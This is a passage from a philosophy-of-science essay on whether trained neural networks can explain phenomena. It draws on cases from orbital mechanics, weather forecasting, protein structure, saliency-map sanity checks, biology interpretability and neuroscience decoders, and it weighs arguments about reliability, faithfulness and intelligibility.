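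Testing a network on images from a different hospital can help show whether it detects a disease or signs that merely accompany it. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this with networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients had come from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from. The networks were highly accurate on new X-rays from the same sources but much less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals. They responded partly to the markers that technicians place on X-rays to label the left or right side of the body, and their outputs changed when the researchers swapped these markers between images.

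In this case, the networks had an excellent record partly because of lettering, so it would have been wrong to conclude from their success that they had found the causes.

Pizzochero and Ratti report a better result. They trained a small image network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using patches cropped from microscope slides at one Dutch hospital. They trained it five times from different random starting points and tested it on slides not used in training, including some from a second Dutch hospital that prepared and stained its slides differently. The average AUC was 0.98 on slides from the first hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from the second.

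Such a small drop suggests that the network was not relying mainly on the first hospital's staining. Pizzochero and Ratti think that success under changed conditions like these is what should raise confidence in a network. But they concede that the result is awkward for the argument from success, because the network did best where the new images resembled the old ones. With k = 10, the median distance score was 0.11 for the patches it classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. Its confidence was also lower for correctly classified patches that were farther from the training images.

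How much a pass like this shows depends on what differed between the two hospitals. The staining differed, so the test could expose a network that relied on it, but it would have missed reliance on anything the hospitals had in common. Each hospital also contributed only ten slides, so the thousands of patches came from few pieces of tissue. DeGrave and colleagues similarly warned that a shortcut learned from X-rays may happen to work at the new hospital too.

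The look of the tissue, like the border of a mole, is only a sign of the cancer, so even a network that predicted accurately at every hospital would not show doctors why the disease spread.

### Kepler, Newton and a network trained on orbits

Planetary motion allows a more direct test, because physicists already know both the regularity and its cause. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This is enough to predict where a planet will be, but it doesn't explain why the planet goes there. Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a force between the planet and the sun,

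F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has taken the same step.

Researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each was a list of positions at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict the next position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet would stay where it was. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

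The researchers then gave the network a little extra training to output the force on a planet instead of its position. They reasoned that a network that already worked with Newtonian quantities should learn this from a few examples. They supplied 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, and the network's estimates of the rest were poor.

In a larger version, the network learned to estimate the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its estimates followed. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities,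 the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

This last comparison is a little unfair to the network, because the simple method was given the planets' masses. The strength of the force depends on a planet's mass, but a light planet's positions reveal very little about its mass, since it would follow almost the same path with a different one. Missing masses can't explain the network's failure on our own solar system, though, because the researchers had rescaled each planet's forces so that its mass no longer mattered. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the law they recovered was still wrong.

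The network's failure to find the force is not so surprising. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses described every orbit and the training task required nothing deeper. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to have kept the information they needed for their task and lost some of the rest.

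Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network first had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this imperfectly, which made it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead. They also added noise to the training data so that the network learned to handle its own small errors.

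They then varied how many past positions the network could use. For each version, they checked how accurately a simple linear formula could read various quantities from the network's internal activity. In the table, 1 means a perfect reading.

| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network encoded the force almost perfectly. Newton's law requires only two, since they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. With a hundred positions, the network encoded the ellipse instead.

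The networks with long memories also made more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between these networks by accuracy would therefore have picked one that encoded the cause less well. I think this is the clearest evidence against the argument from success, because the networks differ in little besides memory.

Being able to read a quantity from a network does not prove that the network uses it, and both versions contained a fair amount of information about both quantities. Liu and colleagues also chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. They describe this choice as a general assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past, but a scientist studying an unknown law might not know how much of the past to leave out.

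A test to distinguish the two networks would have to break the link between the ellipse and the force. Suppose the simulated sun suddenly doubled in mass. By Newton's law, the pull on the planet would double at once, and the planet would leave its old ellipse. A network that only continued that ellipse would miss the change. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that works with forces could handle situations outside its training data.

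*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated orbits without physical labels. Its internal components matched Kepler's rule that a planet's orbital frequency is proportional to a^(−3/2), where a is half the length of the ellipse. The fitted exponent of −1.4991 is remarkably close, but Kepler knew this rule without knowing about gravitational force. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) trains networks to output force, energy and angular momentum as well as positions, so people supply the physics as part of the training. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) draws the general lesson from the orbital case that "predictive equivalence is not mechanistic equivalence".

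Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to supply the missing values. The models weren't told that the values were forces. Since the masses stay the same, the force multiplied by r² should be constant. In one example, the planet was at (−26.06, −7.01) and the force was 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, so r² was about 728 and the product about 0.0212. At the last moment, the planet was at (−20.28, −15.66), so r² was about 657 and the missing force must have been about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

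Most of the models' answers were poor, although Newton's law appears in a great many texts of the kind they trained on. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better. But the result shows why breadth is hard to interpret, because a model can train on many examples of a law and still not use it on a problem that isn't labeled as one.

### Disturbing an artificial atmosphere

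Weather networks have done better on some tests of this kind. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) reports four experiments on Pangu-Weather, an early weather network. The researchers began with average weather, added a local disturbance and examined how the network predicted it would develop. None of the situations resembled the training data.

In one experiment, the researchers added a steady source of heat in the tropics. The network produced the pattern of winds and pressure that theory predicts near such a source, along with large waves that spread towards higher latitudes. In other experiments, local disturbances developed into realistic hurricanes and mid-latitude storms, or the winds adjusted until the effects of pressure and the Earth's rotation balanced. They concluded that the network had encoded realistic physics.

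These experiments are better evidence than another year of accurate forecasts. They use the method of difference, and a network that had only stored past weather maps would probably have failed. Still, the tropics often contain patches of unusually warm air, and past weather includes many growing storms. Pangu-Weather may have learned how such disturbances usually develop and applied that knowledge to an unfamiliar background. This would be useful and fairly general knowledge about the atmosphere, but it need not amount to the laws of motion.

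*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models on a different kind of disturbance, with less favourable results. In a real atmosphere, a tiny change grows quickly and eventually alters the weather over large areas, which is known as the butterfly effect. The models correctly showed errors spreading to larger scales over time, but struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. One possible reason is that the historical record never contains two almost identical days, so a network has little chance to learn how a tiny difference grows.

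Together, the experiments with large disturbances and the butterfly test suggest that such networks have learned how the atmosphere behaves at some scales and not at others. Someone who ran only the experiments with large disturbances might have concluded that the networks contain the physics of the atmosphere, or the opposite after running only the butterfly test.

Another way to test whether a network has learned laws or only familiar patterns is to have it forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. In 2025, Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a network called FourCastNet, including one on all the data and one on data without strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5). The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather overall. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast those in category 5, the strongest, so it had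 not learned from weak storms how strong ones behave.

The researchers also trained versions of the network without the strong cyclones from one ocean region at a time. These versions had some success with category 5 storms in that region, so the network could apply what it had learned in one region to another. It had done more than memorise places, but it had not learned a law that covers storms of every strength, and its overall accuracy did not reveal this.

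FourCastNet is an early network, and newer ones forecast cyclones much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three recent models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. AI models are therefore not generally bad at forecasting dangerous storms.

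This does not overturn Sun and colleagues' result, however, because good cyclone forecasts do not show what a model would do if it had never trained on strong cyclones. The training data still seem to matter a great deal. After additional training on a second set of weather data, the operational models learned its relation between wind and pressure, but the range of storm intensities they forecast stayed close to that of the older data.

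In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show that a weather model can produce storms beyond the historical record. They made small changes to the weather at the start of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and adjusted them step by step until the model turned the storm towards the east coast of the United States. The simulated storm resembled Hurricane Sandy of 2012 but was more intense, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Such simulations may be valuable for emergency planning, but they are weak evidence that a model has found the right causes, because nobody can observe whether the real atmosphere would have responded to the changes in the same way.

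### Altered proteins

The evidence from proteins is also mixed. In 2022, Roney and Ovchinnikov argued that AlphaFold2 had learned something like an energy function. A protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy, so a function that gives the energy of any shape would help to identify the right one. They gave the network candidate shapes for a protein without the usual information about related proteins in other species. Its confidence was a good guide to which candidates were close to the true shape. They suggested that AlphaFold2 normally uses the related proteins to find roughly the right shape, then uses its learned function to refine it.

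If so, the network contains more than correlations between species. But it might instead rank good candidates highly because they resemble the many real proteins it was trained on. Low-energy candidates usually resemble real proteins too, so the result fits both explanations.

In 2025, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill reported tests that distinguish accurate prediction from finding the causes. They tested AlphaFold3 and similar networks, which predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. They changed the amino acids in the pocket that holds the molecule, for example by replacing them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the molecule in place. There are good physical reasons to expect that the molecule would no longer sit there in the same way, but the networks often placed it there anyway, as if reproducing what they had learned about the original protein.

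The two results do not contradict each other, because they concern different networks and judging a protein's shape is a different task from placing a molecule in its pocket. A learned function could also be roughly right for the proteins that evolution has produced and wrong for ones that researchers have deliberately spoiled. That would be enough for many uses in biology, but finding out which amino acids hold the molecule in place would require the network to be right about the spoiled proteins too. Even a perfect energy function would identify only the most stable shape, not the steps by which the chain folds into it.

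## Whether looking inside the network yields explanations of the world

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill would not have found that AlphaFold3 could ignore what holds a molecule in place if they had not thought of removing it. Someone who could see what a network does with its input would depend less on guessing the right test. If opacity stops people from using networks to explain storms and tumours, removing it should make such explanations possible. Computer scientists have developed many methods for making networks less opaque, from pictures of what influenced a single answer to formulas that replace part of a network.

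### Maps of what influenced one answer

Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered to an output, are among the best-known of these methods. Suppose a network turns an input x, made up of the numbers x₁ to x_d, into a score S(x) for some answer, such as "melanoma". The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the score with respect to the input:

E(x) = (∂S/∂x₁, …, ∂S/∂x_d).

Each entry in the gradient measures how fast the network's score would change if one input changed slightly and the others stayed the same. In a photograph, the inputs are the pixels, and researchers colour each pixel according to its entry.

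The toy storm unit computes 0.6x₁ + 0.9x₂ before it applies its threshold, so the gradient of this sum is (0.6, 0.9) every morning. The sum is one and a half times as sensitive to cooling with height as to moisture. Suppose another network computes S = x₁x₂, so that a high score requires both moisture and cooling. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), which varies from one morning to the next.

| Morning | Moisture (x₁) | Cooling (x₂) | Score | Saliency map |
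|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | (0.2, 0.9) |
| Friday | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | (0.9, 0.2) |

The network applies the same rule on both mornings and gets the same score, but the maps are opposites. Someone who saw only Thursday's map might conclude that the network relies mainly on cooling. A gradient describes how the network behaves only very close to one input.

Thursday's map emphasises cooling because cooling was low, so a small increase in it would have raised the score the most. Someone who asks where the score of 0.18 came from may want a different map. A method called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a completely black picture, to the actual input. If the baseline is zero moisture and zero cooling, the method assigns 0.09 to each on both mornings. Both maps describe the network correctly, but a user has to know whether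 she is asking what would change the score or what produced it.

Sullivan thinks that various kinds of saliency testing give people enough high-level knowledge of a network to begin understanding a phenomenon with it. Räz and Beisbart disagree, partly because each saliency map covers only one picture. A network can treat two very similar pictures differently, so a researcher might need an enormous number of maps to work out how it behaves in general. They accept that a map can expose a mistake, such as relying on snow to recognise wolves. But a network whose maps all look sensible may still make mistakes on other pictures.

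How much this matters depends on what someone wants to explain. A forecaster who asks why one particular storm came does not need to know how the network would treat every possible morning. She can work out from Thursday's map that raising x₂ from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the score by 0.09, which resembles an ability on Hills's list, handling similar but different cases. The more serious limitation is that the map explains the score rather than the storm. For the network that forecast algal blooms from the number of swallows, a correct map would highlight the swallows whether or not they cause blooms.

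### Testing the maps

Räz and Beisbart also doubt that saliency maps reliably describe even a single prediction. They cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several popular methods by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether the maps changed.

In one test, the researchers took a network that classified ImageNet photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, redrawing the maps after each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned about birds, so a map that reflects that learning should change. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions of a picture. But the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through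 the network, stayed almost the same. Someone who saw the outline of a bird in such a map could have concluded that the network had recognised its beak, even though the weights were random.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised many layers, the bird's shape was still visible, but the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the answer had disappeared. The shape remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the output retains parts of the original picture.

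In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues used random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done. They trained one network on correctly labelled images and another on the same images with shuffled labels. If a saliency map of a CT scan looks the same when the network has been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis. Plain gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but for a network trained on digits with shuffled labels, they still marked most of the digit as relevant. An edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a neural network, also produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

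*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned how far these results apply, reporting that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the data and the task. The researchers made pictures containing more than one object and trained networks to identify a particular one. Guided backpropagation then passed the modified tests, as plain gradients did. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map for an ordinary picture would look like.

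Plain gradients passed the tests in both studies, so the results do not justify dismissing all saliency maps. They do show that a map's plausibility is poor evidence of its faithfulness, because people tend to find a map plausible when it highlights what they would have looked at themselves.

### Recovering Newton's law from a network

A formula can describe part of a network much more fully than a map can. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the real movements of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They used positions at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013 and kept the last three years for testing. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula for what the network had learned.

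The researchers decided in advance how most of the calculation would go. For each pair of bodies i and j, a small network took in their separation and two adjustable numbers, vᵢ and vⱼ, and produced an arrow Fᵢⱼ with a length and a direction. The rest of the model then had to obey

Fⱼᵢ = −Fᵢⱼ and aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ is the acceleration of body i. The first equation is Newton's third law, that action and reaction are equal and opposite. The second is his second law, that acceleration is total force divided by mass, with vᵢ in the place of the mass. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training so that the network would not treat any direction in space as special, and they put distances on a logarithmic scale because these vary so much.

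The model had to learn how the force depends on distance and mass, and how heavy each body is compared with the Sun. After training, it predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%, but its simulated orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months. Its mass estimates were off by about 9% on average. The worst estimates tended to be for bodies that hardly disturb any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

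The researchers then took 500 examples of the forces that the small network computed and searched for a formula made of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. The computer tried more than a hundred million candidates and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity. The winner was

F = −G m₁m₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and r is its length. Since **r**/r always has length 1, the strength of the force is Gm₁m₂/r², which is Newton's law of gravitation. When the researchers put this formula in place of the small network and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to about 1.6%. The predicted orbits were then as accurate as those from Newton's law with the true masses.

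Vafa and colleagues got five wrong formulas from a transformer trained on orbits, but nobody had built the concept of force into that network. Beisbart therefore sums up the success of Lemos and colleagues as "explanation in, explanation out". They could say that their network contained an explanation only because they had used explanatory knowledge to build it. He still considers the result significant, since so many bodies pull on one another at once. He adds that symbolic regression showed only that certain numbers in the network matched the Newtonian forces, and that people had to identify those numbers as forces.

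This verdict is fair, but it understates how much the researchers learned from the data. Newton's second and third laws are compatible with a force that grows with distance, like the pull of a spring, or one that doesn't depend on mass. The planets' movements ruled these out. The researchers assumed laws of motion and derived a law of gravitation from the data, along with the masses of most of the bodies. Lemos and colleagues say that they could not have done this without their assumptions. Someone who studies schizophrenia has no counterpart of Newton's second law to build into a network.

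*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the approach also produced a previously unknown formula from a detailed simulation of dark matter, the invisible matter that makes up most of the mass in the universe. The formula uses the masses of nearby structures to predict how concentrated the dark matter is. Physicists who accept it still have to work out why it holds, as they once had to with Rydberg's formula for hydrogen.

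### Reading biology out of trained models

Biologists would like to learn from networks in fields where they have no equations to build into a model. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, released in January 2026 by Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining networks, reports one such attempt. Goodfire studied Pleiades, a model with seven billion weights that the company Prima Mente had trained on human DNA. With an added classifier, Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from the short fragments of cells' DNA found in blood.

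The researchers first found that they could accurately read a fragment's length and methylation (a pattern of small chemical tags that affect how genes work) from the network's last layer. But finding biological information inside a network does not show how a predictor uses it, as *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) points out about similar models. So Goodfire split the layer's activity into many components and used gradients to estimate how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were closely related to fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

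They then built a simple, readable model from statistics about fragment length alone and tested it on 25 people from a different study. It had an AUC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95), compared with 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79) for a model based on methylation. With so few people, both figures are very uncertain, and the advantage of fragment length could be much smaller than it looks.

This test gives some support to the claim that fragment length helps predict Alzheimer's, but it doesn't show why. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect the disease or something about how the data were collected, and that only laboratory experiments could establish a biological mechanism. Nobody had done these experiments when it published the result. Even if the link is real, short fragments may be a sign of Alzheimer's rather than a cause, just as a mole's irregular border can be a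 sign of skin cancer.

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on the gene activity of millions of individual cells. They use a process called attention to set how much the calculation for one gene draws on each of the others. Many biologists hoped that strong attention between two genes would reveal that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared these attention patterns with existing experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time in human cells and recorded which other genes responded.

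| What the prediction of a gene's response relies on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes in Geneformer | 0.70 |
| Ordinary correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.70 |
| How much the responding gene's activity normally varies | 0.88 |

The most successful method did not use information about which gene the biologists had turned down. It worked because genes whose activity varies a lot tend to respond to many things. When Kendiukhov combined the network's attention with a few simple facts about each gene, the predictions were no better than with those facts alone.

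Kendiukhov also switched off the 50 of Geneformer's 324 parts whose attention best matched known regulatory links. This made no significant difference to the predictions, while switching off 20 parts at random did slightly more harm. So the attention that resembled real biology did not seem to matter to this task. In a second type of cell, attention predicted responses better than correlation did, but each gene's variability again predicted them better than either.

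Kendiukhov notes that the experiments do not directly test which genes regulate which, since turning down one gene can affect another through several steps. The attention patterns also contained some recognisable biology, such as known interactions between proteins. But a biologist would have had little reason to trust a map of gene regulation drawn from these patterns.

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) finds that interpretability research has had mixed results. It describes the results from models of proteins as more promising than those from models of single cells, but says both have the same limitation, because interpretability is about "interpreting the model, not the world".

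### What reliability and faithfulness leave out

In June 2026, Oh and Jin turned this limitation into a general argument in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They suppose that a scientist has an accurate model and a correct description of how it works. She checks that the model is reliable by comparing its outputs with what happens in the world, and that the description is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves looking at the structure of the phenomenon, by which they mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. She could therefore get perfect results on both checks and still not know whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

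Some networks detected COVID-19 partly from lettering on X-rays. Saliency maps correctly marked the lettering, in the same colours as the lungs. People knew how researchers had collected the images and what radiologists look for, so they could see that relying on the lettering was a mistake and relying on the lungs was not.

A network can rely on the wrong feature without more testing revealing it. Suppose that at every hospital researchers can reach, technicians position sick patients differently from healthy ones. One network responds to signs of disease in the lungs, and another responds to the patient's position. Both make the same predictions for every available patient, so testing at more of these hospitals would not distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but these hospitals have no such patients. Researchers would have to add signs of disease to an image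 without changing the patient's position, or find a ward that positions everyone alike. To do either, they would already have to know something about how disease and position are related.

A faithful description would still be useful here, because it would show that one network uses the patient's position, which any doctor would recognise as a mistake. Oh and Jin are right that the doctor's knowledge comes from outside the network. But doctors could not apply that knowledge without the description, and the same was true in the pneumonia study.

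In the last case, two models agree with the phenomenon for every possible input and no feature is misleading, but only one model is built like the phenomenon. The two networks that predicted whether a hallway light was on are an example. One adds up the raised switches and subtracts two if both are up. The other has one unit that is active when only the first switch is up and another that is active when only the second is up.

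Two wires might run between the switches, one carrying current when only the first switch is up and the other when only the second is up. The network with one unit for each situation would then happen to match the wiring. But if the switches are connected to a chip that counts how many are up, the network that adds is the closer match. Both networks are perfectly reliable in both hallways, and an accurate description of each network is the same in both, so someone has to open the wall to find out which description fits the hallway.

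A scientist who happened to have the matching network and took its description to be true of the wiring would be right, but Oh and Jin argue that this would be luck, because she would have had equally good grounds for trusting the other network. They conclude that reliability and faithfulness cannot by themselves justify a how-actually explanation. They allow that a faithful description can provide a how-possibly explanation or some objectual understanding, but they think even this requires outside support, such as a theory that makes the suggestion plausible or a way of testing it.

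Scientists may be able to make a network share the phenomenon's structure by building causal assumptions into its design, and Oh and Jin accept that a faithful description of such a network can be true of the world. But the design is then a claim about the phenomenon, which the scientists made before training instead of afterwards. Beisbart made a similar point earlier about the network that recovered Newton's law.

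They add that a design settles the structure only down to a certain level of detail. Lemos and colleagues built their model so that forces add up and cause accelerations, but they did not specify how the small network, which had three layers of 128 units, should calculate each force. These layers need not resemble how gravity works. If the scientists had specified every detail by hand, there would have been nothing left to learn from the network.

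### Whether the argument proves too much

The argument seems to apply equally to models that nobody considers opaque. Schelling's checkerboard model has readable rules and produces a pattern that matches real cities, but neither the rules nor the match shows what segregated those cities. Likewise, programmers can describe a weather simulation faithfully because they wrote it, but they are still describing a program. Beisbart, too, says that the difficulty of telling a how-possibly explanation from the correct one is "not specific to DNNs".

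The argument implies only that a model needs more than a good fit and a clear description to explain something. It would be mistaken if it implied that no model can explain anything, but scientists already hold ordinary models to the same standard. Schelling's model needed evidence from surveys, and meteorologists rely on the Navier–Stokes equations partly because engineers have tested them on water in pipes and air in wind tunnels. The argument therefore holds, but it applies to models in general, not just to neural networks.

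This supports Sullivan in one way, as Jensen's diagnosis did, because it means that removing opacity would not by itself produce explanations. But opacity still creates a difficulty, because the user of a network, unlike a conventional modeller, has to find out what the network relies on before she can look for evidence that the same thing matters in the world.

Oh and Jin also group together questions that the hallway example separates. Perfect agreement leaves the wiring unknown but settles some of the causal and counterfactual questions. Both networks correctly predict what will happen to the light if someone flicks either switch. A person who knew nothing about the hallway could use them to learn that each switch affects the light, and could explain why the light went out by saying that someone had flicked the second switch. This is a modest causal explanation, like saying that a balloon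 grew because someone warmed it.

It does so only because people can set the switches by hand. A model that is right about everything people have observed may be wrong once they intervene, as in the blood protein example. The argument is therefore strongest for networks trained on records, such as Deep Patient, and weaker where researchers have tested the network's predictions by intervening.

When looking inside a network doesn't fully establish an explanation, independent evidence can often do so well enough. Physicists have reasons to accept Newton's formula for gravity that don't depend on any network. In 1798, for example, Henry Cavendish measured the tiny attraction between lead balls in a laboratory. Physicists can reasonably use the formula to explain an orbit without first ruling out every imaginable mechanism that would produce the same attraction. Newton himself could not say how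 gravity acts across empty space. How much evidence is enough depends on how detailed an explanation someone wants.

For fragment length and Alzheimer's, most of this evidence is still missing. Researchers could collect blood from many more patients and healthy people under identical conditions, to check that sample handling does not cause the difference. They could also damage brain cells in the laboratory as the disease does and measure the length of the DNA fragments the cells release. If the fragments were shorter, researchers would have begun to explain why patients' blood contains short fragments, though not why the patients became ill.

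Scientists would have gotten the idea of measuring fragment length from the network. Jensen complained that networks leave scientists without a hypothesis about causes, but a faithful description of the network can at least suggest where to look for one.

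## Whether a person must be able to grasp the explanation

An explanation can be as short as "patients' blood contains shorter fragments of DNA," but a faithful description of a network might be an equation with a hundred thousand terms. Suppose a weather network contained such an equation, and researchers had shown that it correctly described what causes storms. Beisbart doubts that a scientist who had the equation would understand why a storm occurred. His conditions require her to reason with the explanation, and one with so many parameters would probably be too complicated for that.

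Philosophers have argued about this problem mainly with examples from neuroscience, where researchers have both simple models that people can grasp and networks that predict much better.

### A trade-off in brain science

In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) argues that neuroscientists have sacrificed understanding to make models of nerve cells better at prediction. One of her two cases is the motor cortex, which controls movement. Researchers record the activity of its cells with implanted electrodes, and a program called a decoder turns the recordings into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm.

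A decoder from 1986 assumes that each cell has a preferred direction and fires fastest when the intended movement is in that direction. It represents each cell as an arrow pointing in the cell's preferred direction, makes the arrow longer the faster the cell fires, and adds the arrows together to predict the movement. If a cell that prefers "down" contributes an arrow of length 3 and a cell that prefers "left" contributes one of length 1, the predicted movement is about 18 degrees left of straight down. A person can see without calculating that more firing from the second cell would turn the movement further left, so the decoder is intelligible by de Regt's standard. The decoder also falsely assumes that the cells' preferred directions are evenly spread, but researchers used this approach for nearly three decades.

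Sussillo and colleagues later trained a recurrent neural network, a type with feedback loops, to do the same job. It was faster and more accurate than the best decoder of the older kind, and it worked better when the cells' responses changed from day to day. But the researchers could not say even roughly how a cell's firing related to the movement the network predicted.

Chirimuuta's other case is vision. Early models assumed that a cell adds up the light falling on some parts of its field of view and subtracts the light falling on others. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed with photographs. Networks can predict responses to natural scenes, and one did so fairly well even though it was trained only on cells' responses to random flicker, like television static.

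Chirimuuta thinks the trade-off will remain even once researchers learn to read networks. The cells seem to compute something complicated, so an accurate model has to be complicated too. Even if scientists could write out a network's equation, it would have so many terms that they could not see how changing one would affect the result. She expects the same trade-off in other sciences only where the target is similarly complicated and researchers want predictions that hold outside the laboratory. The trade-off does not arise everywhere. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* includes the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who described a nerve cell's electrical pulse with only four variables and a handful of parameters.

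Chirimuuta allows that a network can explain a cell's response in some senses. For instance, it can show how the cell would have responded to a different picture. But it does not show why the cell computes this function and not another. The older models provided a possible answer, which is that adding and subtracting light in this way efficiently encodes what the eye receives.

A false model can therefore give more understanding than an accurate one, and Chirimuuta accepts this. Someone who thinks that understanding requires truth could reply that the older models are roughly true of cells responding to dots and bars, and give understanding only of those responses. Most of the trade-off would remain, because people could reason only with the simple models and would still need the network to predict responses to photographs.

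It is less clear that neuroscience as a whole has lost anything, because a laboratory that trains a network can keep its older models. The field would lose understanding only if researchers stopped building models that people can grasp. Chirimuuta ends by asking whether science should keep a place for such models.

### Partly understanding a better model

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps people understand the brain. Their example is a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model simply adds two of them, which he can do perfectly in his head. Alice has a more accurate formula, but she mixes up the multipliers and always forgets the fifth factor. To put invented numbers on this, let the factors be 1, 2, 3, 1 and 1, and let the correct result be

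0.8 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.0.

Bob predicts 1 + 2 = 3. Alice swaps the first two multipliers, leaves out the last term and predicts

0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.8.

Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob, although she understands her own model less well.

The example is persuasive partly because Alice's formula has only five terms. She knows most of the factors that matter and can say roughly what would happen if one of them changed. Nobody could half-remember a formula with 50,000 terms in the same way. The example also relies on predictive accuracy as the measure of understanding, and Chirimuuta denies that accurate prediction is enough for understanding.

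A better argument is that the number of parameters in a network can make the explanation it contains seem much larger than it is. In the image classifier InceptionV1, more than 50,000 parameters are involved in detecting curves. Researchers who examined them found that they carry out a simple procedure, which can be described in a few English sentences, and then rebuilt this part of the network by hand.

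Crook and Kästner also argue that scientists seldom get their understanding from a single model. They combine models with experiments, diagrams and background knowledge, and a network can add to their understanding even if nobody fully understands the network itself. One example is working memory, which holds information for a few seconds. Some neuroscientists suspect that it depends on brief changes in the strength of connections between cells. Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks with and without such changes to remember items during a delay. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with these changes were less affected by the loss of connections, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex in primates. This gave some support to a hypothesis that people could already state.

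Crook and Kästner are right that using networks need not reduce what neuroscientists understand. But in both examples, people ended up with something they could grasp, either a short procedure or a hypothesis about connections. Neither example shows that anyone could understand the brain with a network whose shortest correct description had 50,000 terms. Their argument shows that a person can understand the brain without grasping the whole model, but not that she can do so without grasping an explanation.

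### When the target is also a network

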